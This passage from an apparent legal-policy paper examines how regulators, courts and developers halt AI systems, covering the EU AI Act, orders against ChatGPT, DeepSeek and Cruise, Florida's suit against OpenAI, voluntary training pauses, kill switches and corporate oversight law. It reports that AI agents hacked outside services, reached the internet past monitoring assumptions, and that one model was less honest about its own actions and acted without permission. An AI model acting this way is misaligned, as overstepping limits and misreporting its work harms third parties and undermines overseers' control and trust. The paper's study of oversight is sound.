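This gives the findings an outside check without a lawsuit, but only if someone objects. Other authorities may stay silent because they agree or because they haven't read the file, so a court should give little weight to approval by silence.

Three other articles cover special cases. Article 80 lets an authority act when a company has wrongly classified its system as not high-risk. Article 83 lets it act when paperwork is missing, and Article 82 when a system complies with the rules but is still dangerous. After an authority uses Article 82, the Commission decides whether the national measure was justified and may propose other measures, but Perez points out that the article lacks the rule requiring every other country to do the same.

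### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the act in July 2026. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for systems in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Articles 79 to 83 have applied since August 2, 2026, but until the postponed duties take effect, an authority that wants to use Article 79 must find a breach of a duty already in force.

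That mainly leaves prohibited practices and the transparency rules. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the act) reproduced by Springlex, the procedure covers both. The Omnibus also prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. This prohibition began to apply on December 2, 2026, so an authority can now ban a "nudification" app more easily than a dangerous medical or hiring system. An authority might argue that a system not yet subject to any duties automatically "complies" with the act and therefore falls under Article 82. A court could reasonably answer that the article assumes there are duties to comply with.

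The Omnibus also moved oversight of the best-known chatbots from national authorities to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office now has exclusive power under the act over providers of systems built on their own general-purpose models, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure, courts and products under other safety laws. It has the powers of a national authority, and must notify the authority in each country where it intends to restrict a system. A national authority that suspects a breach can send the AI Office a reasoned request, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

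Four months is a long time if a chatbot is causing harm, but the AI Office can move faster on its own initiative. Its exclusive power covers only the AI Act, so data-protection authorities can still act under their own law.

### General-purpose models

Under Article 93, the Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate," request that the provider of a model underlying these systems comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

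Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk across the EU. The article sets no such condition for requesting a withdrawal, although withdrawal is the harsher measure. A court would probably require comparable evidence anyway, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. The withdrawal power covers only the market, so a provider could withdraw a model from Europe and continue training it.

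Article 94, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces it, gives providers of these models the same rights under Article 18.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds detailed procedural rules, in force since August 10, 2026. Most of the new rights belong to a provider facing a fine. The provider receives the Commission's preliminary findings, the non-confidential version of every document cited in them, and at least 21 days to respond in up to 50 pages. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the other documents on the file without redactions, except for internal and certain confidential papers. Its own employees cannot. This protects competitors' secrets, but it also keeps those documents from the engineers most likely to spot a mistake.

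None of these rights expressly applies to a request to withdraw a model. A company gets more procedural protection before it has to pay than before it has to take its product off the market, as it would under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

The rules also let the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. This standard is sensible for an emergency, but it does not cover a dangerous model whose provider has broken no rule. The regulation also sets no time limit for the measures, whereas the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires interim measures to run for a specified period.

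A provider might also argue that the Commission lacks the power to order interim measures. Article 93 does not mention them, and an implementing regulation is supposed to fill in a law's details, not add important new powers. The Commission could answer that it can already request a withdrawal and that the regulation only describes how to do so quickly.

The regulation is strongest on evidence. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers in the previous 12 months. An authority with this access could produce findings like those in the Model M example instead of relying on the developer's figures.

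### Five orders that regulators issued

Regulators had halted AI systems under older laws well before these powers applied. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used its power under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to limit or ban the processing of personal data. Brazil's data-protection authority had a similar power, and California's motor-vehicle department used its control over permits.

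| Order | Main grounds | Time to respond | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, a companion chatbot (Italy, February 2023) | Risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people; no age checks | 20 days, after the order took effect | The Garante suspended the order in June 2023 and fined the developer €5 million in 2025 |
| ChatGPT (Italy, March 2023) | No legal basis for training on personal data; poor information for users; inaccurate answers; no age checks | 20 days, after the order took effect | Service resumed after four weeks; a court in Rome later annulled a €15 million fine |
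| DeepSeek (Italy, January 2025) | Inadequate answers about what data it collected and why | 20 days to answer questions, but the order came after two | The Garante opened an investigation |
| Meta's AI training (Brazil, July 2024) | No valid legal basis; unclear information; obstacles to opting out; use of children's data | Five working days to show compliance, after the order | The authority lifted the order after Meta accepted a compliance plan |
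| Cruise robotaxis (California, October 2023) | Cars unsafe for public use; misrepresented safety information | After the suspension | The driverless permits never returned |

The Garante's president signed the ChatGPT order alone, as the authority's rules allow in urgent cases, and its board later confirmed it. The short order listed the suspected breaches but did not explain why a warning notice or an age check would not have been enough in the meantime. It covered the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT throughout the country.

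The Garante did better on April 11, when it published conditions for lifting the order. By the end of the month, OpenAI had to explain its use of data, choose a different legal basis for training, let people object, and ask users their age. It had until the end of September to introduce a stronger age check. OpenAI met the April conditions and resumed service on April 28. The Garante could accept a promise on the stronger age check because it had separated what OpenAI had to do before restarting from what could wait.

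The fine came in December 2024, and the Rome court annulled it in March 2026. The ruling concerned the fine and came nearly three years after ChatGPT had returned, so it was of little use as a check on the halt.

DeepSeek's case moved faster because the company refused to engage. On January 28, 2025, the Garante asked it what personal data it collected and whether it used the data for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The Garante called this completely insufficient and issued its order on January 30. The Garante had little evidence about the system itself, but DeepSeek had little basis for objecting to that because it had not answered the questions.

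The Brazilian order is the closest of the five to a halt on training. Meta had changed its privacy policy so that it could train AI on public posts by Brazilian users. The authority suspended that part of the policy and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day Meta did not comply. It explicitly found an imminent risk of serious harm that would be hard to repair. When Meta asked it to reconsider, the authority refused but gave the company another five working days, and Meta switched off some of its generative AI tools in Brazil. The authority lifted the order on August 30, 2024, after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier to opt out, and exclude the data of people under 18. Meta could train on other countries' data throughout, so the order limited the data it could use but did not stop it from developing models.

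On October 24, 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits because of physical danger. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date. The department said Cruise had shown officials a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise said it had shown them the full video.

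A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that poor internet connections had interfered and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal officials a false report about the crash. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later. The finding of misrepresentation mattered because the department depended on the company's own recordings. If a regulator cannot trust the evidence that a system is safe, it has a reason to stop the system even before knowing exactly how dangerous the system is.

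None of these five disputes led to a court ruling on whether the halt itself was lawful, so it is hard to say how many of the orders courts would have upheld. Because negotiating was usually quicker than suing, a company's decision to accept a regulator's conditions is poor evidence that the regulator was right.

### China, South Korea and Vietnam

The Asian laws in Perez's survey also let regulators issue an order before hearing from the company. They have few provisions on reasons or hearings, so a company would have to rely on general administrative law for these protections.

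Under Article 21 of China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, regulators can warn a provider or order corrections. If the provider refuses to make them, or the circumstances are serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, officials must disclose the facts, reasons and legal basis before imposing a penalty, and consider the provider's defense. The provider can demand a hearing before being ordered to suspend its business, which probably includes a suspension under Article 21. It can ask for administrative reconsideration within 60 days or sue, usually within six months, but the order normally stays in force during the review.

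In court, the Chinese agency has the burden of proof and may not gather new evidence from the company or witnesses on its own during the case. On paper, this is close to the American rule against after-the-fact reasons, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and are unlikely to overrule the national internet regulator on a sensitive matter.

South Korea can halt AI through an emergency shutdown or a minister's order to end a breach of its AI act. Its Administrative Procedures Act generally requires officials to give the company advance notice, at least ten days to comment, and reasons. Officials can skip the notice when public safety requires urgent action. They can also leave out the reasons in an urgent case, but must supply them afterwards if the company asks. The company normally has 90 days to sue, and a court can suspend the order if it would cause harm that is hard to repair.

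Vietnamese agencies can require the suspension or recall of a system after a serious incident. Perez describes an additional power to halt systems that were already running when the law took effect in March 2026 if they pose a risk of serious harm. This is the law's only express power to halt a system before an incident. It lasts for a transition period of 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, and will have fully expired by September 2027. Vietnam has no general statute on administrative procedure like South Korea's, and companies have no comparable general right to a hearing before an order. They can complain to the agency within 90 days or sue within a year.

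### Regulators and consumer groups that went to court

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many large technology companies for the whole EU. At the end of an inquiry, it can order a company to stop processing data, but under Irish law it must apply to the High Court for an urgent suspension. It first did so in August 2024, against the social network X. X had used European users' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, from May 7, but did not begin offering them an opt-out until July.

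The case came before a judge within days. On August 8, X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected between May 7 and August 1. In September it made that commitment permanent, and the Commission dropped the case. The application worked about as quickly as Italy's order against DeepSeek, but the court never ruled on whether the training was lawful. The Commission opened an inquiry into that question in April 2025.

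In spring 2025, Meta announced that on May 27 it would begin training AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organization, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne, Germany, to stop the training. The court heard the case on May 22 and refused the request the next day.

In a preliminary examination, the judges found that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training and could not achieve the same result by less intrusive means. They gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public, that users could object, and that Meta removed some identifying details. They also noted that the Irish Commission, Meta's lead regulator, did not plan to intervene.

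Hamburg's data-protection commissioner disagreed with Meta and had begun an urgent proceeding under the GDPR, which lets a national authority bypass the lead regulator and impose measures on its own territory for up to three months. He dropped the proceeding on May 27, after the Cologne ruling, saying that a separate German measure would not help when Europe needed a uniform approach. The court's refusal thus helped end a proceeding that it had no power to decide. Whether this prevented a needless halt or let unlawful training go ahead depends on a legal question that the judges had examined only provisionally.

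These cases were about privacy, but Florida has asked a judge to stop a company from developing AI because, the state argues, the technology is dangerous. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). OpenAI moved the case to federal court, as WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reported in July. In September the federal judge sent it back to state court for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

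On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without "independent third-party guardrails and approval" (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). It would also bar the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, presenting the product as safe, and letting the chatbot use first-person language.

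*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists the incidents the motion cites. Besides the Hugging Face breach, they include an attack by OpenAI's agents on the coding service RubyGems and attempts to hack US government websites. The motion also cites OpenAI's Sam Altman, who told the United Nations Security Council on September 23 that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. Florida argues that OpenAI has in effect endorsed the injunction.

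An executive can favor rules for the whole industry without agreeing to a court order against one company. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reports that OpenAI made this distinction in its reply, offering to work with states on industry-wide policies. The executive's statements are still good evidence, because a court has less reason to worry about its own inexperience when the developer says that the danger is real.

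The bigger weakness is the loose connection between the claims and the remedy. If OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, a judge could order it to change its marketing, but the deception would not by itself show that training an unreleased model breaks Florida's consumer law. The hacking incidents are more relevant to training, but their direct victims were other companies and governments. The demand also covers "any" model, however small, and as reported it does not specify who would give the approval or what OpenAI would have to show. A court blocked the Interior Department's first drilling moratorium for a similar lack of precision. It is also unclear how far a Florida judge could control training in other states.

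According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), Florida also argues that it need only show a substantial likelihood of winning, not irreparable harm, because the consumer statute expressly allows injunctions. That rule makes sense for stopping a misleading advertisement, since the public loses little if the judge is wrong. Applied to a halt on AI development, it could let a court grant the order without properly weighing the harm a mistaken halt would do. Requiring a judge's approval before a halt would then provide much less protection.

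On November 18, 51 days after Uthmeier filed the motion, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed it as under deliberation. OpenAI's own training pause was in effect when he filed and ended three days later.

### Speed, records and mistakes

A regulator that can order a halt itself can act as soon as it is ready, but going to court can also be quick. X conceded within days of the Irish application, and the Cologne court ruled before Meta's training began. Both cases had a clear legal basis, a short list of demands and a court that dealt with them at once. Florida spent weeks arguing about which court should hear its case and then asked for an unusually broad order. None of these cases involved a danger moving so fast that a regulator would need to act before going to court or have a judge available immediately.

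A regulator that can order a halt itself can begin with a thin record and improve it later, as the Garante did with its conditions for ChatGPT. But it may never do so if the company has already given in. A regulator that must first go to court has to organize its evidence before the halt, and the company can challenge that evidence before a neutral judge. The Cologne court published reasons that other courts and companies could use. The X case shows that this benefit is lost if the parties settle, so a law that requires regulators to go to court first should also require them to publish their main findings even when the company agrees to stop.

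The designs also lead to different mistakes. An order-first regulator is more likely to stop a system that should have kept running, and the halt may end before a court can rule that it was wrong. Under a court-first design, a harmful system is more likely to keep running while the regulator prepares its case or after a judge wrongly refuses to halt it. How serious each mistake is depends partly on what is being stopped. A developer can resume an interrupted training run from its saved weights, whereas it is very hard to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model, and stolen weights cannot be recovered. That favors letting a regulator briefly stop a training run on its own authority. Withdrawing a product can immediately deprive users of a service they rely on, so there is a stronger reason to involve a judge early, unless the danger is too immediate to wait.

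## Companies that halt their own models

OpenAI had already voluntarily paused training of its most capable models when Florida asked a judge to stop it from developing new ones. A voluntary halt requires no statute or hearing, and the people who order it can act within minutes and know the model better than a regulator would. However, they work for the company that profits from the model, and outsiders usually learn only what the company chooses to publish.

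### The written policies

The largest developers have published policies on when they will hold back a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One feature they share is a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. The three best-known policies differ in how firmly they commit to this.

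| | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No fixed trigger since February 2026; Anthropic would delay if it led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe | "High" capability requires safeguards before release; "Critical" capability requires them during development too | A model reaches a "critical capability level," or early-warning tests show it getting close |
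| Decision-maker | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance councils |
| Required record | Regular risk reports | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards | A safety case before release, and before some large internal uses |
| Outside review | Outside reviewers for some risk reports | Outside tests when the company thinks them warranted | Outside testers at the company's discretion; it may warn governments of a serious risk |

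Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped that commitment in its February 2026 revision, arguing that a pause by one careful company would let less careful ones set the pace. OpenAI kept its triggers for a pause. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, however, the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall level of risk does not rise. OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition was met.

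OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. Two careful people could read the same test results and disagree about which trigger applies. OpenAI also planned to publish its capability and safeguards reports with each model launch, so there may be no public report on a model it never launches.

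OpenAI's board has more formal power than the policy's word "oversight" implies. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and it can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. In October 2025, OpenAI also made commitments to Delaware's attorney general that require the company's directors to put its mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests on safety questions. These commitments give the attorney general grounds to ask why a release went ahead.

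In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) is vague about who conducts these reviews, stating that the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" be involved.

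### OpenAI's pauses

On August 18, OpenAI published two reasons for its two-week August pause, the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The company had decided on August 7 that Astra might be at that level, which under its framework required safeguards during development. Some of the news was public by August 10, when *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, carried a report that the company had halted some "internal activities."

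The written trigger worked roughly as intended. But the August post included no test results that would let outsiders judge whether Astra had crossed the threshold or whether two weeks was long enough. Perez cites an independent investigation that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published on August 26. It examined how the agents had behaved at Hugging Face, not OpenAI's decision about when to resume training.

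According to the August post, OpenAI expects teams that receive a highest-priority alert to pause the work unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on staff who want to continue. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly a fifth of what the monitored models use to produce output.

The rule did not work smoothly in September, when the automatic stop failed and caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped," in OpenAI's words as quoted by NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Within about a week, the company published the most specific reasons given for any voluntary halt of 2026. It explained that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm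 that it had closed the gap and carry out further red-teaming (deliberate attacks on its own system to find weaknesses), according to the conditions quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

That statement lacks an end date but has most of what a good halt order needs. It identifies the failed assumption, the activities that must stop, and what the company must show before they resume. However, nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that it had met the conditions, and training resumed on October 1. OpenAI later described some weaknesses that its red team had found and engineers had fixed. It has since trained its frontier models without live internet access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not explained what improvements would justify restoring that access.

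OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* relays a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor, and more prone to press ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's Sam Altman described the cancellation as ordinary business, since the model would not have been good for users. He may well be right, which makes voluntary halts hard to count, because withholding a bad product can look the same as averting a danger.

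### Safety cases and the central halt system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft. On September 29, OpenAI published guidelines for training runs. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those industries do, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines recommend storing transcripts of agents' activity in a form that nobody can later edit. A reviewer could then be confident that the evidence predated the decision. The court could not find such earlier evidence in the Pentagon's file on Anthropic.

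A safety case can also make a halt easier to justify. Once a developer has written down its assumptions, it has a reason to stop if one of them fails, even if nobody yet knows how much danger resulted. OpenAI used this reasoning in September. The reasoning doesn't help when the assumption that fails is one nobody thought to write down.

OpenAI has also built a central system that can cut off a model's output. Before a model produces anything for a research job, the system checks whether the job is still authorized. Output stops within 35 seconds when staff or a monitoring tool revokes the authorization, and it also stops if the system fails, as OpenAI's *Control Room* explains. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that research jobs involving agents must have an approved safety case. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system or figures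 on how often it has stopped a job.

The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop, so a faster switch would not have settled the confusion in September about whether to stop the run. A log of who saw each alert, what they decided, and when they decided it would at least let a reviewer work out why that stop took two and a half hours.

### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic was slower to disclose its halts, revealing a February rollback and an April freeze only on August 31, at least four months after they happened and two weeks after OpenAI's post. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had paused some reinforcement learning after agents in test environments took unauthorized action on the internet. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, noted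 that Anthropic had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

A company's reasons for a halt are much harder to test when it gives them months later. By August, Anthropic knew how the episodes had turned out, and outsiders could not tell what its staff had believed in February. A court would be suspicious of a regulator's explanation that first appeared that late. Anthropic had no legal duty to explain a voluntary halt, so a late account is better than none, but it deserves less weight than a note written on the day of the halt.

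Anthropic disclosed its next halt first to investors, in its stock-market filing of October 26. It had delayed a new model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned in the filing that such delays could hold back its revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

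On November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced in an essay that pretraining would start in January instead of November. He now gave security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend) as the reasons. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company was moving technical staff to safety work and setting up computing systems to better protect the weights.

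Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the two announcements describe one delay, presented as a risk before the listing and as leadership after it. The dates fit that reading, but the blog's stronger objection is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough. "Enough progress by January" is a much vaguer test than OpenAI's September test, which at least specified a gap that engineers could check.

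The filing gives outsiders some protection, as the same blog concedes. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits and penalties, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. But securities law does not require that the delay be long enough or that the new protections work.

### Why courts rarely second-guess directors

A shareholder who thought Anthropic's delay too costly, or too short, would get little help from a court. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts apply the business judgment rule. Under this rule, courts presume that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that the decision served the company. Unless the shareholder rebuts that presumption, the court will not consider whether the decision was wise.

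The reasoning resembles the argument for deferring to regulators, since judges know less about the business than directors do. Another reason is that shareholders chose to invest in a risky company, and directors who had to pay for every bad outcome would avoid risks that shareholders want them to take.

Directors can lose the protection if they decide without informing themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the board of a railcar-leasing company approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without seeing the agreement or any study of the company's value. The Delaware Supreme Court held the directors grossly negligent, although the sale price was well above the market price of the shares. The state legislature then let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty.

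A director with a personal stake in the decision can also lose the protection of the business judgment rule. But that kind of conflict is narrower than the one at issue here. A director who owns shares has the same financial interest as the other shareholders, so under corporate law there is generally no conflict when the director votes to keep a profitable model running. The rule was not designed for the people the model might harm, who are not shareholders.

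Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people their companies affect. This makes it easier for directors to justify halting a profitable model, but it gives the public no right to sue if they don't. In Delaware, only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. With Anthropic valued at about $1.3 trillion, 2 percent would be $26 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply. A pension fund could easily meet it, but the victim of a cyberattack usually could not.

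### Directors who do not look

The business judgment rule protects decisions, so it does not protect a board that never considered a danger. *In re Caremark* (1996) established that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious legal problems to their attention. Later rulings added that directors must not knowingly ignore the problems it reports. Shareholders seldom win these claims because they have to show bad faith, not just poor supervision.

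*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows what bad faith can look like. For years, tests found listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in the plants of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. In 2015 contaminated ice cream killed three people. The company recalled everything it had made, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A shareholder sued the directors and lost in the lower court.

The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule that managers must report problems. The minutes of its meetings contained no sign that anyone had told the directors about the alarming test results. Managers ran food-safety programs and government inspectors visited, but the court held that this was no substitute for the board's own effort to oversee food safety, which is "mission critical"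 for a company whose only product is ice cream.

In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery applied *Marchand* to Boeing's board after the two 737 MAX crashes. Shareholders alleged that the directors had no committee for aircraft safety and had treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The board had left the aircraft flying between the crashes, so the suit was in effect about a failure to halt flights. The judge let the claim proceed, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

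For a company whose main product is a powerful AI model, model safety is surely as central as food safety was for Blue Bell. A board that never discussed a dangerous test result would be exposed to liability. But *Caremark* mainly concerns breaches of law. In 2009, a Delaware court refused to apply it to Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages, because taking business risks is a normal part of running a company. If no law forbids training a dangerous model, directors can argue that the danger was a business risk. That defense is weaker once a statute requires a developer to follow its own safety policy, as California's now does.

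### Minutes, and what shareholders can see

Shareholders learn what a board discussed through section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose. A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing needs some credible evidence of it, though much less than it would take to win a lawsuit. The *Marchand* plaintiff obtained Blue Bell's minutes this way and built the case mainly on what the minutes left out.

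Amendments in 2025 narrowed the right. Shareholders can now usually get only formal documents, chiefly the minutes and the materials that directors received. If the company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent, which may include emails. A board that wants to keep its emails private therefore has a reason to take proper minutes. The company can also insist on confidentiality, so the public may learn nothing from a successful inspection.

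The Model M example shows how a record protects directors whichever way they decide. Suppose two boards receive the same report of the model's successful attacks and failed isolation checks. The first stops training for 30 days, at a cost of $10 million a day. The second lets training continue under constant supervision after staff remove the model's network tools. Both boards hear from the engineers who ran the tests and from someone who disagrees with the recommendation. Their minutes record the alternatives, expected costs and reasons.

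If a rival overtakes the first company during the halt, the first company's shareholders lose money, but a court will not make the directors pay the $300 million. If the second company's model later does serious damage, the court will examine what its board knew and considered, which the minutes will show. A third board that never saw the report has no such record to defend itself with, even if nothing goes wrong for years.

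This protection also covers directors who are wrong. Even if the second board had badly underestimated the danger, good minutes would defeat most claims against its members. The law therefore encourages directors to look at the evidence but doesn't require them to judge it correctly. Lawyers may also draft minutes that mention every option but reveal little about why the board chose one. Records of what the directors saw, such as the test report and any written objection from staff, are more useful to a reader.

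Someone who suffers damage could still sue the company for negligence, and the business judgment rule does not apply to such suits. The victim might be able to use candid minutes to prove that the company knew of the risk.

### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main law requiring developers to tell a public authority about serious safety problems. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. About every three months, they send the office a summary of the catastrophic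 risks they see in their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. Such deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test and injured nobody, fell outside the definition. The law does not require a developer to report a halt or a decision not to halt. Incident reports are confidential, and the state's first public summary is not due until 2027.

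Even the frameworks focus on models in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU AI Act, covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. A decision to stop or continue a training run may therefore involve none of the documents the law requires.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's law but allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. Because the deadline is so short, the state would often receive the report while the company was still deciding what to do, and so would have an account written before anyone knew the outcome.

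SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a violation of the act. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass its reports to their directors at least quarterly. A director who has received such a report can hardly claim ignorance in a later *Caremark* suit. New York's act has no comparable section, so employees there rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

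### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

In September 2026, several leading developers, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with President Trump to police their own models. Breaking the agreement would not in itself be illegal. Scripps News reports that Amodei went further in his November essay, calling for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, and for risk assessments that cover models used only inside a company.

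Amodei has also proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. According to Perez, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea on September 12, the day Amodei first published it, and Altman committed OpenAI to it. An embedded evaluator could read the original test results, ask engineers what they thought at the time, and notice a decision to continue that the company never announced.

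Anthropic has tried something close to this. It invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff about the pace of its research, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR's work shows that outsiders can study a developer's internal operations and publish their findings, though it covered the general pace of development, not whether a particular halt was justified. An evaluator that depends on invitations also has to consider whether it will be invited again. The arrangement would be stronger if the company could not end it alone and if both sides agreed in advance on what the evaluator may publish.

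### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI showed how fragile such access can be. On October 9, the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

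The three fired researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

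Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose work involves outside evaluators can still share something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who annoy it. To judge them, a neutral reader would need the rule as it stood at the time, the messages, and evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material. The company's investigation file is not public.

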